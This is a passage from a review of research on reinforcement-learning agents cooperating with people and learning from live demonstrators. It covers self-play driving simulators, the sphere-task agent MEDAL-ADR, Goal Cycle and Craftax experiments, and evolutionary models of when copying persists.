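Fictitious Co-Play is less useful when a person wants something that the reward doesn't favour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The agent still added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soups worthless. Its training partners had all learned to maximise the same reward, so they aimed for the same soup and differed only in how they made it. The paper proposes adding training partners with different preferences,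 including preferences that lower the score.

### Driving with half an hour of human data, or none

Drivers also depend on conventions. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out that self-play gives agents no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. Copies of the same agent may also drive closer together than people find comfortable, because each can rely on the others to behave as it would.

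They trained simulated drivers by self-play with a reward only for reaching a destination. Some also had a KL penalty towards a clone of 30 minutes of human driving. In 10,000 new traffic scenes, the drivers collided at these rates:

| Other vehicles | Without human data | With the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same agent | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Recordings of human drivers | 27.3% | 14.7% |

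The penalty cut collisions by about a quarter among copies and by almost half among recorded people, as we would expect if it mainly taught the agents human conventions. But among recorded people, the agents with the penalty left the road more often (in 9.3% of scenes, compared with 7.0% for those without it), perhaps because the clone itself often drove off the road.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used no human driving data. In their simulator, Gigaflow, an agent drove 1.6 billion kilometres of practice in under ten days. It then beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five.

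Gigaflow's agents still received a good deal of information about human conventions through their reward, which favoured staying in lane and facing the right way, and penalised running red lights and stop signs. People had therefore specified several rules that the agents might otherwise have learned from recordings. Each simulated driver also had its own random weighting of these rewards, which the other drivers couldn't see. Some were cautious, some ran traffic lights, and a few drove against the traffic. An agent had to cope with all of them, much as a Fictitious Co-Play agent does with its varied partners.

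The weightings also let a user make Gigaflow's driver more cautious or more aggressive after training, without human data. But the user can adjust only the aspects of driving that the designers chose to include.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the first approach with far more practice in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, training agents on 20 billion steps of simulated driving, or about 63 years. Without human data, the agent caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes with recorded drivers. Adding a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%. More data made little difference, with rates of 0.6% for three hours and 0.8% for thirty. The agent with the penalty also drove at a more human pace, and 2% of the collisions it caused were at more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for the agent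 without it.

The agent started reinforcement learning with random weights. The human data affected training only through the penalty, so its benefit could not have come from pretraining by imitation.

Cornelisse and colleagues criticise Gigaflow for needing nine reward terms, each of which its designers had to tune. But their own comparison is with an agent that had only a very simple reward, and nobody has yet shown what half an hour of human data would add to Gigaflow. *TerraZero* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that a human penalty ties an agent to recorded behaviour, whereas self-play could explore beyond it.

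Other recent results suggest that Gigaflow's success depended on more than the amount of practice. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that training for up to 100 billion steps did not by itself prepare agents for traffic that behaved differently from them, and credited Gigaflow's varied rewards with solving this problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The agents performed worse than Gigaflow's and ignored stop signs. They also relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, as we would expect from agents that had practised mainly with copies of themselves.

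All of these driving tests ran in simulation. Recorded drivers follow their original paths whatever the agent does, and may drive into it. Gigaflow's benchmarks used simple programs to control most other vehicles, some of which followed the routes of real drivers. Neither kind of test captures how a live driver might respond to an odd manoeuvre, whether by noticing it and making room or by misreading it and crashing.

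### Is human data only a temporary start?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents are approaching the limits of what they can learn from human data and will come to learn mainly from their own experience. A stronger version of this view is that, in every domain, researchers need imitation only until their methods are good enough to train an agent from scratch. The usual reply is that some tasks have so many possible solutions that an agent would take impractically long to find a good one without a human prior to narrow the search.

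Go, Minecraft and two-player Diplomacy all provide evidence that agents can succeed without human data. DreamerV3 found Minecraft diamonds without it, though with simpler controls than VPT had. In Diplomacy, DORA found a better way to search the enormous number of possible actions, which had seemed a good reason to start from human games. AlphaStar's ablation suggests that human data does matter, since the version without it remained very weak. But that experiment was short, and a later method may not need the human prior that an earlier one did.

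Seven-player Diplomacy, Overcooked and driving present a different problem. In Diplomacy, DORA found a strategy that worked very well with copies of itself but less well with other players. Both sides of the dispute treat human data as a way of finding high reward, but in these settings an agent can also use it to learn which of several good strategies other people are using. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play alone can't guarantee good cooperation with people, even with unlimited computing power, because nothing in the game determines which convention people have adopted.

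This information can also come from sources other than recordings. Gigaflow's designers wrote much of it into the reward, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent gets some of it from its partner's moves during the game. Silver and Sutton's proposal also allows for other sources, since the experience they describe can include feedback from people. An agent that learns from its partner during play can adapt to a person with unusual habits, whereas a clone mostly reflects what is common in its data. But this works only if training has taught the agent to respond to that kind of behaviour, and the agent that put onions in the tomato soup had never needed to respond to it.

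## Training experiments with demonstrators in the environment

The agents that played Overcooked and Diplomacy with people had to watch their partners because they shared a task. An agent can also benefit from watching a demonstrator that knows something it doesn't or can do something it can't. Researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning can teach an agent to make use of such a demonstrator without any reward for copying. These experiments are the main evidence for the live-demonstrator route.

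### Following a teacher for reward

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2019, first released in 2017), Borsa, Heess and colleagues put a learner and a teacher in a two-room grid world. In each episode, one of the eight corners contained a goal. The teacher knew which one and went there, then reappeared somewhere else and returned to the goal. The learner had to reach the goal itself to earn a reward.

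When the learner could see the goal, the teacher did not affect how fast it learned or how well it finally performed. We would expect this from the tabular argument, since the teacher's movements gave the learner no new information. When the goal was hidden, the best an agent could do alone was visit all eight corners. An agent with a teacher did no better at first, but it eventually learned to use the teacher's movements and reached the goal much sooner.

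The researchers then limited the learner's view to an area the size of one room, so it had to keep up with the teacher to learn anything from it. In mazes of two or more rooms, the teacher now helped even when the goal was not deliberately hidden, because the goal was often too far away to see. The learner learned to find the teacher, get close to it and follow it, and could do this in a nine-room maze without further training.

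However, the agent had learned to use the teacher's information without always copying the teacher. When the learner could move diagonally and the teacher could not, the learner chose diagonal moves more than half the time. In another test, two fruits looked the same to the learner, and the learner lost a point for taking the one that rewarded the teacher. A learner with memory worked out which fruit the teacher was heading for and took the other one. A person could therefore direct such an agent by demonstration only if following the person had been rewarding in training.

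The agent also came to depend on the teacher. Without one, it waited in its starting room unless it could already see a goal. Borsa and colleagues fixed this by hiding the teacher with a probability of 0.25, then raising it in steps to 1. By the end, the agent could find goals by itself.

This process stored the useful knowledge in the agent's weights. The agent learned to search the maze through practice and did not have to remember a demonstration from earlier in the episode. The experiment shows that a demonstrator can help train an independent agent, but Borsa and colleagues do not report whether that agent would still have followed a teacher if one had returned.

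In a more realistic physics simulation, a four-legged learner followed a ball-shaped teacher. It reached the goal much earlier in training than a learner without a teacher, even though it and the teacher moved in completely different ways and sometimes collided. Once the teacher was removed, both learners eventually performed equally well, so the teacher affected only the speed of learning in this experiment.

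### Why ordinary agents ignore experts

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) studied experts that were more skilled than the learner but, unlike the teacher in the maze, had no secret information about the current episode. Its game, Goal Cycle, inspired the sphere task. Three identical goal tiles lie on a 13 × 13 grid, and agents must visit them in an unknown order. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it visits and for each correct tile after that, and loses 1.5 points for a wrong one.

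Two experts shared the grid with the learner. The researchers had trained them on the game by reinforcement learning, starting with a small penalty for wrong tiles and gradually raising it. In each episode, the experts had to discover the correct order of tiles by trial and error. All agents turned from red to blue as they collected points and back to red after a mistake, so the learner could see who was doing well.

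An agent with a standard learning algorithm did not benefit from the experts. In every run, it learned to collect the guaranteed point from the first tile and then stop, as agents did when they trained alone.

Ndousse and colleagues explain this with a simpler example, in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal to earn any reward. A basic policy-gradient algorithm updates the weights by

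Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ,

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the weights to make action aₜ more likely, and Rₜ is the discounted reward that the agent earns after that moment. Suppose a beginner watches an expert open the door but never gets through it. Every Rₜ is zero, so the whole update is zero and the beginner learns nothing from what it saw. It would have to earn some reward by following the expert before it could learn that following helps.

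The researchers solved this with an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective that doesn't depend on reward. The network predicts the agent's next view from its current view and action, and the loss is the average absolute error of the prediction. If an expert walks across the view, the network can't predict the next view well without learning how experts move. The demonstration therefore changes the weights even in an episode with no reward. The loss doesn't train the agent to copy the expert, so the agent can still learn to ignore an expert if following it leads to low scores.

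With this loss, learners ended with a higher score than the experts in most of the five runs that included experts, although some learners failed completely. The successful learners waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed once the order was clear. The prediction loss did not help agents that trained without experts, which still stopped after one tile.

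The researchers also removed the penalty for wrong tiles, so that a wrong guess only lost the learner time. Learners then had little reason to rely on the experts and learned to solve the game much as the experts did.

### The comparison with cloning

Ndousse and colleagues also trained agents by behavioural cloning. The clones learned from the experts' own observations and actions, which the social learners never received. In the three-tile game, most social learners did better than the clones.

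The difference was clearer when the researchers moved the agents to new environments without further training. One had four tiles, and so six possible orders instead of two. The others were a maze and a four-room building, each with a single goal. Each environment had new experts at its task. In all three, the clones did worse than the experts they had learned from. The social learners followed the new experts and easily beat the clones and the agents that had trained alone.

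This supports the claim that live demonstration makes it easier to adapt an agent to a new task. But the experiment used basic clones. These had imitated experts that didn't need to follow anyone, so their training data contained few useful examples of following. They also received no further reinforcement learning and, unlike GROOT, had no separate input for a demonstration. Recordings of players who follow one another might produce a clone that can follow too. The recordings and the live demonstrations also both came from artificial agents, so the comparison involves no human prior.

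The experts' skill also affected the results. Learners that trained with less skilled experts still did better than agents that trained alone, but they surpassed their experts in only one run in five.

Like the agents in the maze, these learners could become dependent on experts. In one run, the agent first learned to find the order by itself, but after about 500,000 episodes it began to rely on the experts. Its score without them then fell because it no longer risked trying tiles. The researchers continued training from that point with experts in only 25% of episodes. At least in this run, the agent kept its ability to follow experts and also did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

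### The ingredients of MEDAL-ADR

An agent that can follow a demonstrator only while the demonstrator is present needs a person to stay with it for the whole task. MEDAL-ADR's designers wanted an agent that could watch a demonstrator for a few minutes and then continue alone. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes how they trained it on the sphere task, in terrain with hills, walls and barriers. The agent has to jump over some barriers and crouch under others. It senses its surroundings with 196 rays, each of which detects the nearest object in one direction.

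The name lists the ingredients: memory, expert, dropout, attention loss and automatic domain randomisation. The designers trained agents without each of them, using ten random starting points for each version:

| Ingredient | What it does | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Carries information through the episode | Agent fails to solve even part of the task |
| Expert | Shows the correct order | Agent fails to solve even part of the task |
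| Attention loss | Trains the memory to represent where the expert is | Agent fails to solve even part of the task |
| Expert dropout | Hides the expert for parts of the episode | Agent learns faster but can't remember the demonstration |
| Automatic domain randomisation | Keeps a varied range of tasks at a suitable difficulty | Agent hardly learns complex tasks if they don't vary, and does well on only some if they vary but don't adjust to its progress |

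The attention loss is a narrower version of the prediction loss in Goal Cycle, in which the network predicts only the expert's position relative to the agent. The training program uses the correct position to calculate the error, but the agent never receives it as an input and doesn't need it after training. The loss is zero when the expert is hidden.

The designers also examined the trained networks and found that the activity of individual units in the agent's memory indicated whether an expert was present. An agent trained without the attention loss represented the expert's presence much less clearly, which suggests that the loss works by making the network detect the expert.

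Borsa and colleagues phased out their teacher over the whole of training, which encourages the agent to learn to do without one. Expert dropout instead happens within an episode. At each time step, the expert can disappear or reappear with a certain probability, so the agent may lose sight of it halfway round a circuit. Since the circuit's order changes in every episode, the agent does best by remembering what the expert has just shown it.

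The experiments don't quite show that all these ingredients are necessary, although the designers call them a minimal sufficient set. The designers tested the first four on simpler agents that lacked automatic domain randomisation, so the full agent might not need one of them. For instance, the adaptive tasks might give it enough easy practice to notice the expert without the attention loss.

### Measuring cultural transmission

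To measure how much an agent gains from a demonstrator, the designers compare its scores under three conditions. The expert is present throughout the episode (full), only for the first half (half), or not at all (solo). If E is the expert's own score, the cultural transmission score is

CT = ½ · (full − solo)/E + ½ · (half − solo)/E.

Suppose the expert scores 20, and the agent scores 18 when the expert is present for the whole episode, 16 when it is present for half, and 4 alone. The first term is ½ × 14/20 = 0.35 and the second is ½ × 12/20 = 0.30, so CT is 0.65.

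The following invented examples, also with an expert that scores 20, show what different values can mean:

| Agent | Full | Half | Solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows perfectly but remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Can't do the task at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the task perfectly without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

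A CT near zero can mean either that the agent fails even with a demonstrator or that it succeeds without one, so CT is hard to interpret without the raw scores. During training, a fall in CT might mean that the agent has lost its ability to copy or that it no longer needs the demonstrator. The two agents with a CT of 0.75 also behave differently, and only the second would be much use to someone who wanted to give a demonstration and leave.

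### Demonstrations by a person

At intervals during training, the designers tested the agent on tasks it never trained on, with a recording of a human team member as the demonstrator. Unlike the bots, the person took a few seconds to get their bearings and didn't follow exactly the same path on each circuit.

On tasks with four spheres and no obstacles, CT reached 0.85 by the end of training. An agent that only follows would score about 0.75, which suggests that this agent was also remembering what it had seen. The test world was larger than any in that training run. The 0.85 comes from a single run, and CT was lower with five spheres.

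A separate test measured memory more directly by removing the demonstrator after 900 steps and continuing the episode for several more periods of 900 steps. MEDAL-ADR kept scoring well for several of these periods, whether the demonstrator had been the bot or the person, although its training episodes had been only two periods long. An agent trained without dropout did badly as soon as the demonstrator left.

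In flat, empty worlds, the agent could remember any five-sphere circuit, however often the path crossed itself. With six spheres, it could remember only circuits that didn't cross themselves, although it could still follow a bot around the others. It could also follow a bot in worlds with very rough terrain and many obstacles, but it didn't remember the route afterwards.

### Which way round?

A high CT shows that demonstrations help, but an agent might do better only because the presence of another figure prompts it to start exploring. To rule this out, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* borrows a test from animal research that was first used with budgerigars in the 1960s. An animal watches a demonstrator solve a problem in one of two equally good ways. If the animal then tends to choose the way it saw, it has probably learned this from the demonstrator.

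The sphere task suits this test because both directions round the correct circuit earn the same reward. The designers ran episodes in pairs, with a bot going round one way in the first and the other way in the second, and checked which way the agent went. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed was in the bot's direction. An agent that ignored the bot would have matched its direction about half the time.

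This is the best evidence that a demonstration can direct such an agent. The reward did not favor either direction, and the agent's choice depended completely on the demonstration. VPT sometimes followed habits learned from human play instead of its text instructions, as in the pickaxe test. MEDAL-ADR showed no such habit in its choice of direction. The bots had gone each way equally often during training, so the agent could not learn that one direction was normal.

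However, the demonstrators in this test were bots. The tests with human recordings show that the agent can learn from a person's movements, but the designers don't report a similar count of directions for those tests. The two options in the bot test also had equal value, so we can't tell whether the agent would follow a person who wanted something that earned less reward.

All the human recordings came from one person, who headed straight for the goals, so the designers acknowledge that they can't draw statistical conclusions about people in general. Bots provided all the training demonstrations, and a demonstrator has few sensible ways to behave in a navigation task. Following someone through a landscape is also much easier than copying how they use a tool, since the agent mostly has to go where they went.

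It is also unclear whether the agent remembers the order of the colours or just a path over the ground. The designers suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the demonstrator disappears but keeping the order the same. The difference matters for their example of a kitchen robot. If the robot remembered only where the chef had walked, its knowledge would be useless once someone moved the spoons.

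### An open world where experts did not help

The sphere task was designed to make a demonstrator useful. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tried similar ideas in Multi-Agent Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. Agents gather materials, make tools, eat, drink, sleep and fight monsters. In each episode, they earn a point for each of 22 achievements and gain or lose a little when their health changes.

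The researchers first trained experts by reinforcement learning, then trained new agents in the same world with them. In the solo condition, the experts were still there but invisible to the learner, so every learner could use tools that the experts had left behind. The half condition hid the experts after the first 50 steps of each episode. Learners obtained the following numbers of achievements, with and without an auxiliary loss for predicting the other players:

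| Condition | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert visible throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Expert visible for 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Expert invisible | 15.44 | Not reported |

The experts averaged 15.84. CT was −0.056 without the loss and −0.010 with it, both within the margin of error of zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that agents have little ability to learn from others in this game, and that better methods are needed.

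The raw scores suggest another explanation. The solo learners were already almost as good as the experts, so a learner that learned to match the experts exactly would have gained only 0.4 achievements, a CT of about 0.025. The experiment could not have detected a gain that small, because its margin of error was about 0.08. A learner would have had to become much better than the experts to produce a clear result, as some did in Goal Cycle.

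CT also measures something different here. For MEDAL-ADR, all three scores come from the same trained network under different conditions, so CT measures whether that network can use a demonstration. Ye and colleagues instead trained a separate agent for each condition and compared how well the agents had learned. An agent that gained nothing from experts during training might still be able to follow an expert in a new task.

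The game also gave agents less reason to watch demonstrators. Unlike the order of the spheres, the recipe for a pickaxe is the same in every episode, so an agent only has to learn it once.

Agents in Craftax also tended not to stay near one another, and they can't learn from an expert they can't see. When the researchers added a reward for staying close, the agents followed each other but earned fewer achievements. Following left less time for exploring and collecting materials, and the agents apparently didn't learn enough from one another to make up for it.

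With experts present, average scores were slightly higher with the auxiliary loss than without it, though the differences could be due to chance. When four beginners trained together without experts, the loss made them worse at almost every achievement. They did even worse when they had to predict their own surroundings as well as the other players, even though predicting the whole view had worked well in Goal Cycle. An auxiliary loss uses some of the network's capacity and training, which may be wasted if there is nothing to learn from the other players.

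Agents did benefit from the presence of other agents in another way. In more than 90% of the cases where an agent used a crafting table, another agent had made it. This let agents skip some of the work and reach harder achievements more often than an agent alone in the world. But they were using what others had made without learning how to make it, so these benefits would disappear if the others left and took their tools with them.

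### What remains after the expert leaves

Demonstrators can also affect an agent's lasting knowledge by changing what it experiences during learning. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated this in a 10 × 10 grid with walls and rewards of different sizes. They wanted to understand how people and animals learn from each other without working out what others are thinking. Each learner spent ten episodes with an expert and then ten alone.

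The researchers gave the learners one of two simple copying rules. Decision biasing sometimes makes the learner step towards the expert. Value shaping raises the learner's estimated value for any action the expert takes in a particular place. They combined each rule with two kinds of reinforcement learner. A model-free learner stores only how valuable each action has been. A model-based learner also stores where each action leads and uses this to practise on simulated moves.

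While the expert was present, all the learners that copied did better than those that learned alone. Once it left, the results depended on the combination:

| Learner | Decision biasing | Value shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Fell below a model-free learner that had always been alone | Stayed at about the same level |
| Model-based | Kept improving and became the best of all | Stayed at about the same level |

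The model-free learner that stepped towards the expert had explored little beyond the expert's path, so it hadn't learned what to do elsewhere. The model-based learner had been on similar paths, but it could use its model of the grid to plan new ones. In further tests, the researchers swapped two of the rewards or changed the starting positions after the expert left. The same model-free learner failed again, while the model-based learners recovered.

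Most of the learners that copied also ended up with knowledge closer to the expert's than learners that had always been alone. Their estimates of which actions were valuable were more like the expert's, and the model-based learners also had more similar models of how the grid was connected. They had no access to the expert's knowledge, but copying led them to the places where they could learn it themselves.

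The model-free learner's failure may look worse than it should. Keßler and colleagues tuned the social learners to maximise reward during the ten episodes with the expert, but tuned the solo learners for all 20 episodes. This would favour settings that made the social learners rely heavily on the expert. The model-free learner also ignored walls when working out how to get closer to the expert, so it sometimes tried to walk through them.

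These learners differ from MEDAL-ADR in two ways. The researchers built in the rule for copying, so the simulations don't show that reward would lead an agent to discover it. The learners also kept updating their stored values throughout, so what they gained from the expert carried over into later episodes, whereas MEDAL-ADR keeps nothing from one episode to the next.

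## Whether learners keep copying once they outperform the demonstrator

Reinforcement learning keeps improving an agent, while the demonstrator it trains with usually stays the same. If the agent becomes the better player, it will earn more reward by ignoring the demonstrator than by following it. People would then lose the ability to direct the agent by showing it what to do. MEDAL-ADR's designers saw copying fade in this way in one of their simpler training runs and found a way to sustain it.

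### Four phases of a training run

The run used an easy version of the sphere task, with four spheres in a small, flat world without obstacles. The agent had a memory, an attention loss and an expert bot that came and went during each episode, but the tasks did not get harder as it improved. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* tracks the agent's score and its CT, which measures how much it gains from the expert, and divides the run into four phases:

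| Phase | CT in training | Score | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Low | Hardly improved | To move around and perceive the world |
| Following | Rose to 0.75 | Rose | To follow the bot |
| Remembering | Approached 1 | Kept rising | To continue the circuit while the bot was hidden |
| Independence | Fell back towards 0 | Still rising | To find the order without the bot |

The agent's score kept rising in the last phase, so the fall in CT does not mean that the agent got worse. It had learned a strategy the designers call experimentation, in which it tried spheres, used the points it gained or lost to work out the correct order, and then repeated that circuit. It could also complete the circuit more efficiently than the bot, which is programmed to pass through the centre of every sphere, although touching the edge is enough to score.

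The designers say that experimentation did not emerge without earlier social learning. An agent that trained alone learned to avoid spheres, so it never got the results it needed to work out an order. Social learning probably helped because following the bot led the agent to collect many points from spheres, after which it was worth risking one point to find the order. If so, the demonstrator had a lasting effect even though copying faded, because the agent kept exploring in a way the demonstrator never had.

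The evidence that agents need to copy to learn to experiment is weaker than it sounds, because Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the run with agents that trained alone on five spheres, where the order is much harder to guess. An agent might learn to experiment by itself in the run's easier game. In Goal Cycle, the earlier game with tiles, the experts learned to find the order by trial and error without a demonstrator because Ndousse and colleagues raised the penalty gradually. Copying is therefore probably not the only way to get an agent to experiment.

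The four phases also come from a single run, which the designers chose as representative. And a CT near zero doesn't show whether the agent could still follow the bot. The designers could have checked this with their direction test. If the independent agent still went the same way round as the bot, a person could still direct it, at least when both directions earned the same reward. But they report this test only for the final agent, which had trained on tasks of increasing difficulty.

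### Making the tasks harder

The designers used automatic domain randomisation (ADR) to keep learners copying. The training program draws each task's settings, such as the size of the world, from a range. It widens the range to include harder tasks when CT in training rises above an upper threshold, and narrows it when CT falls below a lower one.

In the first test of this method, the program controlled only the size of the world. All worlds were 16 metres across at first. Whenever CT exceeded 0.8, the program raised the maximum size by a metre, up to a limit of 37 metres. CT rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7 for the rest of the run, so the agent never became independent.

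The full version also varied the terrain, the obstacles, the bot's speed and how often the bot disappeared. CT in training stayed between 0.75 and 0.85, partly because the program used those two values as thresholds for choosing tasks. When the tasks started to get harder after about 100 hours, the agent got worse at learning from the recorded human in the test tasks. The program stopped making the tasks harder until the agent recovered, at around 150 hours.

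A potential weakness of this method is that ADR makes the tasks easier whenever CT falls, whether the agent can't keep up with the expert or no longer needs the expert. Easier tasks help a struggling agent, but they would make an independent agent need the expert even less. ADR therefore has to raise the difficulty before the agent becomes independent, because it may not be able to restore copying afterwards.

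It is also unclear why larger worlds should preserve copying. The size of the world doesn't affect the number of possible orders, so an agent with four spheres can still find the right order with at most one mistake. An expert is somewhat more useful in a world more than twice as wide, because a wrong turn wastes more time and the spheres are harder to find. But learning to get around ever larger worlds may also have delayed when the agent could experiment efficiently. If so, copying might still fade once the tasks stopped getting harder, and only a much longer run at the maximum size could rule this out.

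### Skill and information

The method also depended on unusual experts, bots that the preprint calls "oracles" because the program gives them the correct order in every episode. They are otherwise mediocre. They navigate by simple rules, jump or crouch when they bump into a barrier, and don't always take the shortest path. The agent could become a better navigator than the bots, but it started every episode without the correct order, which both the bots and the person who recorded the human demonstrations had.

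Someone demonstrating a real task may not know anything about the current episode that the agent doesn't, and a demonstrator's skill can become less useful as the agent learns. A person who is better than the agent at jumping over barriers is useful to watch for a while, but jumping works the same way in every episode. Once training has stored this skill in the agent's weights, another demonstration adds nothing. Information about the order of the spheres stays useful because the order is different in each episode, so the weights can't store it and the agent has to find it out again every time.

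The other experiments with live demonstrators fit this explanation. In Borsa and colleagues' maze, a teacher helped when the goal was hidden but made no difference when the learner could see it. Experts made no measurable difference in Craftax, where the recipes never changed and the solo learners were already about as good as the experts.

In Goal Cycle, most of the learners that trained with the best experts outscored them and still watched them. The experts had no secret information, but watching them let learners avoid the penalties for wrong guesses, and learners had little reason to rely on them when there was no penalty. Agents therefore seem to watch a demonstrator when its behaviour gives them information they lack and can't get more easily, regardless of whether it is more skilled.

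The demonstrator still has to be skilled enough for its behaviour to reveal what it knows. An agent would learn nothing about the order of the spheres by watching someone wander between them at random, even if that person knew the order.

An agent that outperforms a person may still not know things the person knows, such as what the person wants. Suppose a kitchen robot can cook six dishes perfectly, and the chef wants one of them tonight. The robot earns 10 points for the right dish and nothing for any other. It can find out which dish the chef wants by watching which ingredients the chef takes out, but it loses 1 point for the delay. Watching earns it 9 points, while guessing earns 1.7 on average. Watching is just as useful if the chef is a much worse cook than the robot.

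However, suppose the chef wants the same dish nine nights out of ten. Once the robot has learned this, it can average 9 points by always making that dish, so it gains nothing by watching. And if its reward depends only on how well it cooks, not on whether anyone wanted the dish, it earns 10 points without watching and 9 if it watches. An agent will therefore keep watching people to learn what they want only if their wants affect its reward and are hard to predict, and if it has no easier way to find out, such as asking.

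Training would have to include people or bots who want different things. In Overcooked, an agent that had trained with many partners still put onions in a tomato soup, because all of those partners had wanted the highest score. The sphere task lacks this variety too, since the bot and the agent always benefit from the same order. Ndousse and colleagues suggest that future work study experts whose goals differ from the learner's.

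An experiment could test this argument by giving each demonstrator a preferred direction round the circuit and rewarding the agent only for going that way. The demonstrator would be slow and clumsy, the difficulty would stay fixed, and training would continue long after the agent had become the better navigator. The agent should keep watching if its attention depends on the demonstrator's information, but if it depends on the demonstrator's skill, CT should fall as it did in the easy four-sphere world.

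Even an agent that kept watching the demonstrator would treat their behaviour as evidence about how to earn reward. It might use this evidence without copying the demonstrator's methods, and it would not necessarily let the demonstrator overrule it.

### Why copying can undermine itself

Anthropologists and biologists have studied a similar problem in evolution, where natural selection determines whether copying survives. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagines a species called the snerdwump with two possible behaviours, only one of which suits the current environment. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability u, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be the right one.

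Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which behaviour is right, and others copy a random member of the previous generation. The right behaviour adds b to a baseline fitness of w, and the wrong one subtracts b. Individual learners always get it right but pay a share c of the benefit for finding out. If a proportion p of the population copies, and copying costs nothing, the two kinds of learner have these fitnesses:

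individual learners: w + b(1 − c)

copiers: w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)].

Rogers illustrates this with w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8. Individual learners have a fitness of 1.1. A rare copier has 1.2, because almost everyone it might copy has just checked the environment. But if everyone copies, nobody checks, and fitness falls to 1.0, the same as for guessing. Copying spreads until about 56% of the population copies, at which point everyone has a fitness of 1.1, the same as if copying had never evolved.

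Biologists call this Rogers' paradox because people generally assume that culture has been good for our species. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes individual learners as producers of information and copiers as scroungers. But the paradox depends on the model's assumptions. *Model 18*, an online tutorial that rebuilds Rogers' model, also presents a learning strategy that does raise the population's average fitness.

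The sphere agent avoided this problem because the program gave its experts the correct order in every episode. The problem could arise if each generation of agents demonstrated for the next, as the preprint suggests. If those demonstrators had mainly learned by copying, they might pass on behaviour that nobody had checked for many generations. It could also arise with human demonstrators, since someone who learned a task by watching an agent would have little new to show it. The comparison with snerdwumps is imperfect because each snerdwump either copies or finds out for itself, whereas an agent can learn to switch between the two.

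### A tournament of copying strategies

In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) studied copying through a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize, which drew 104 strategies. Each strategy controlled simulated individuals that could choose among 100 behaviours, whose payoffs occasionally changed. In each round, an individual could try a new behaviour to learn its payoff, observe what someone else was doing, or perform a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn anything. Individuals that earned more had more offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

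The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing others, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would do best. When the researchers altered it to learn only by trying new behaviours, it finished last among the ten finalists.

Observing others took as long as trying something new, and in the tournament's first stage 53% of observations taught the observer nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour. Copying was still worthwhile because individuals tended to perform the best behaviour they knew, so the observer benefited from their earlier choices. Under the tournament's exponential distribution of payoffs, the best of four random behaviours is worth, on average, about 2.1 times as much as a single random behaviour. Copying did poorly in simulations where the researchers removed this advantage.

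The simulated individuals couldn't recognise one another, so a strategy had no way of picking out the most successful individuals to copy. Copying paid anyway, partly because changes in the environment kept making old knowledge worthless. The best strategies did most of their learning when payoffs fell, and discountmachine gave less weight to older information. It estimated the current value of a behaviour as

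w(1 − q)ⁱ + w̄[1 − (1 − q)ⁱ],

where w is the remembered payoff, i is the number of rounds since the individual learned it, q is the estimated chance of a change in each round, and w̄ is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. If the individual saw a payoff of 10 five rounds ago, the average is 1 and q is 0.1, the estimate is 6.3. The older the information, the closer the estimate gets to the average.

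The tournament also supports Rogers' warning. When Rendell and colleagues filled a population with a single strategy, the strategies that had done best in the tournament tended to earn the least. Those that relied on copying needed others to discover things for them.

These results support the idea that learners keep copying as long as they need new information. But people wrote the strategies, and observing others was an available move, so the tournament doesn't show that reinforcement learning would discover copying. It also doesn't show that copying always helps a strong agent. An agent that already knows a behaviour worth 3 gains nothing from watching someone whose best behaviour is worth 2, even if that person chose it carefully.

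A laboratory study with people also suggests that the difficulty of finding a solution matters. In *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, 80 students searched for good solutions in a simulated hunting task, and 60 of them could copy demonstrators. For half of the students, the best solutions lay within a narrow range, which made them hard to find by gradual improvement. Copying overcame this difficulty. This fits with ADR's use of harder tasks to maintain copying, although the students copied artificial demonstrators programmed in advance.

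### Useless steps, reliable informants and prestige

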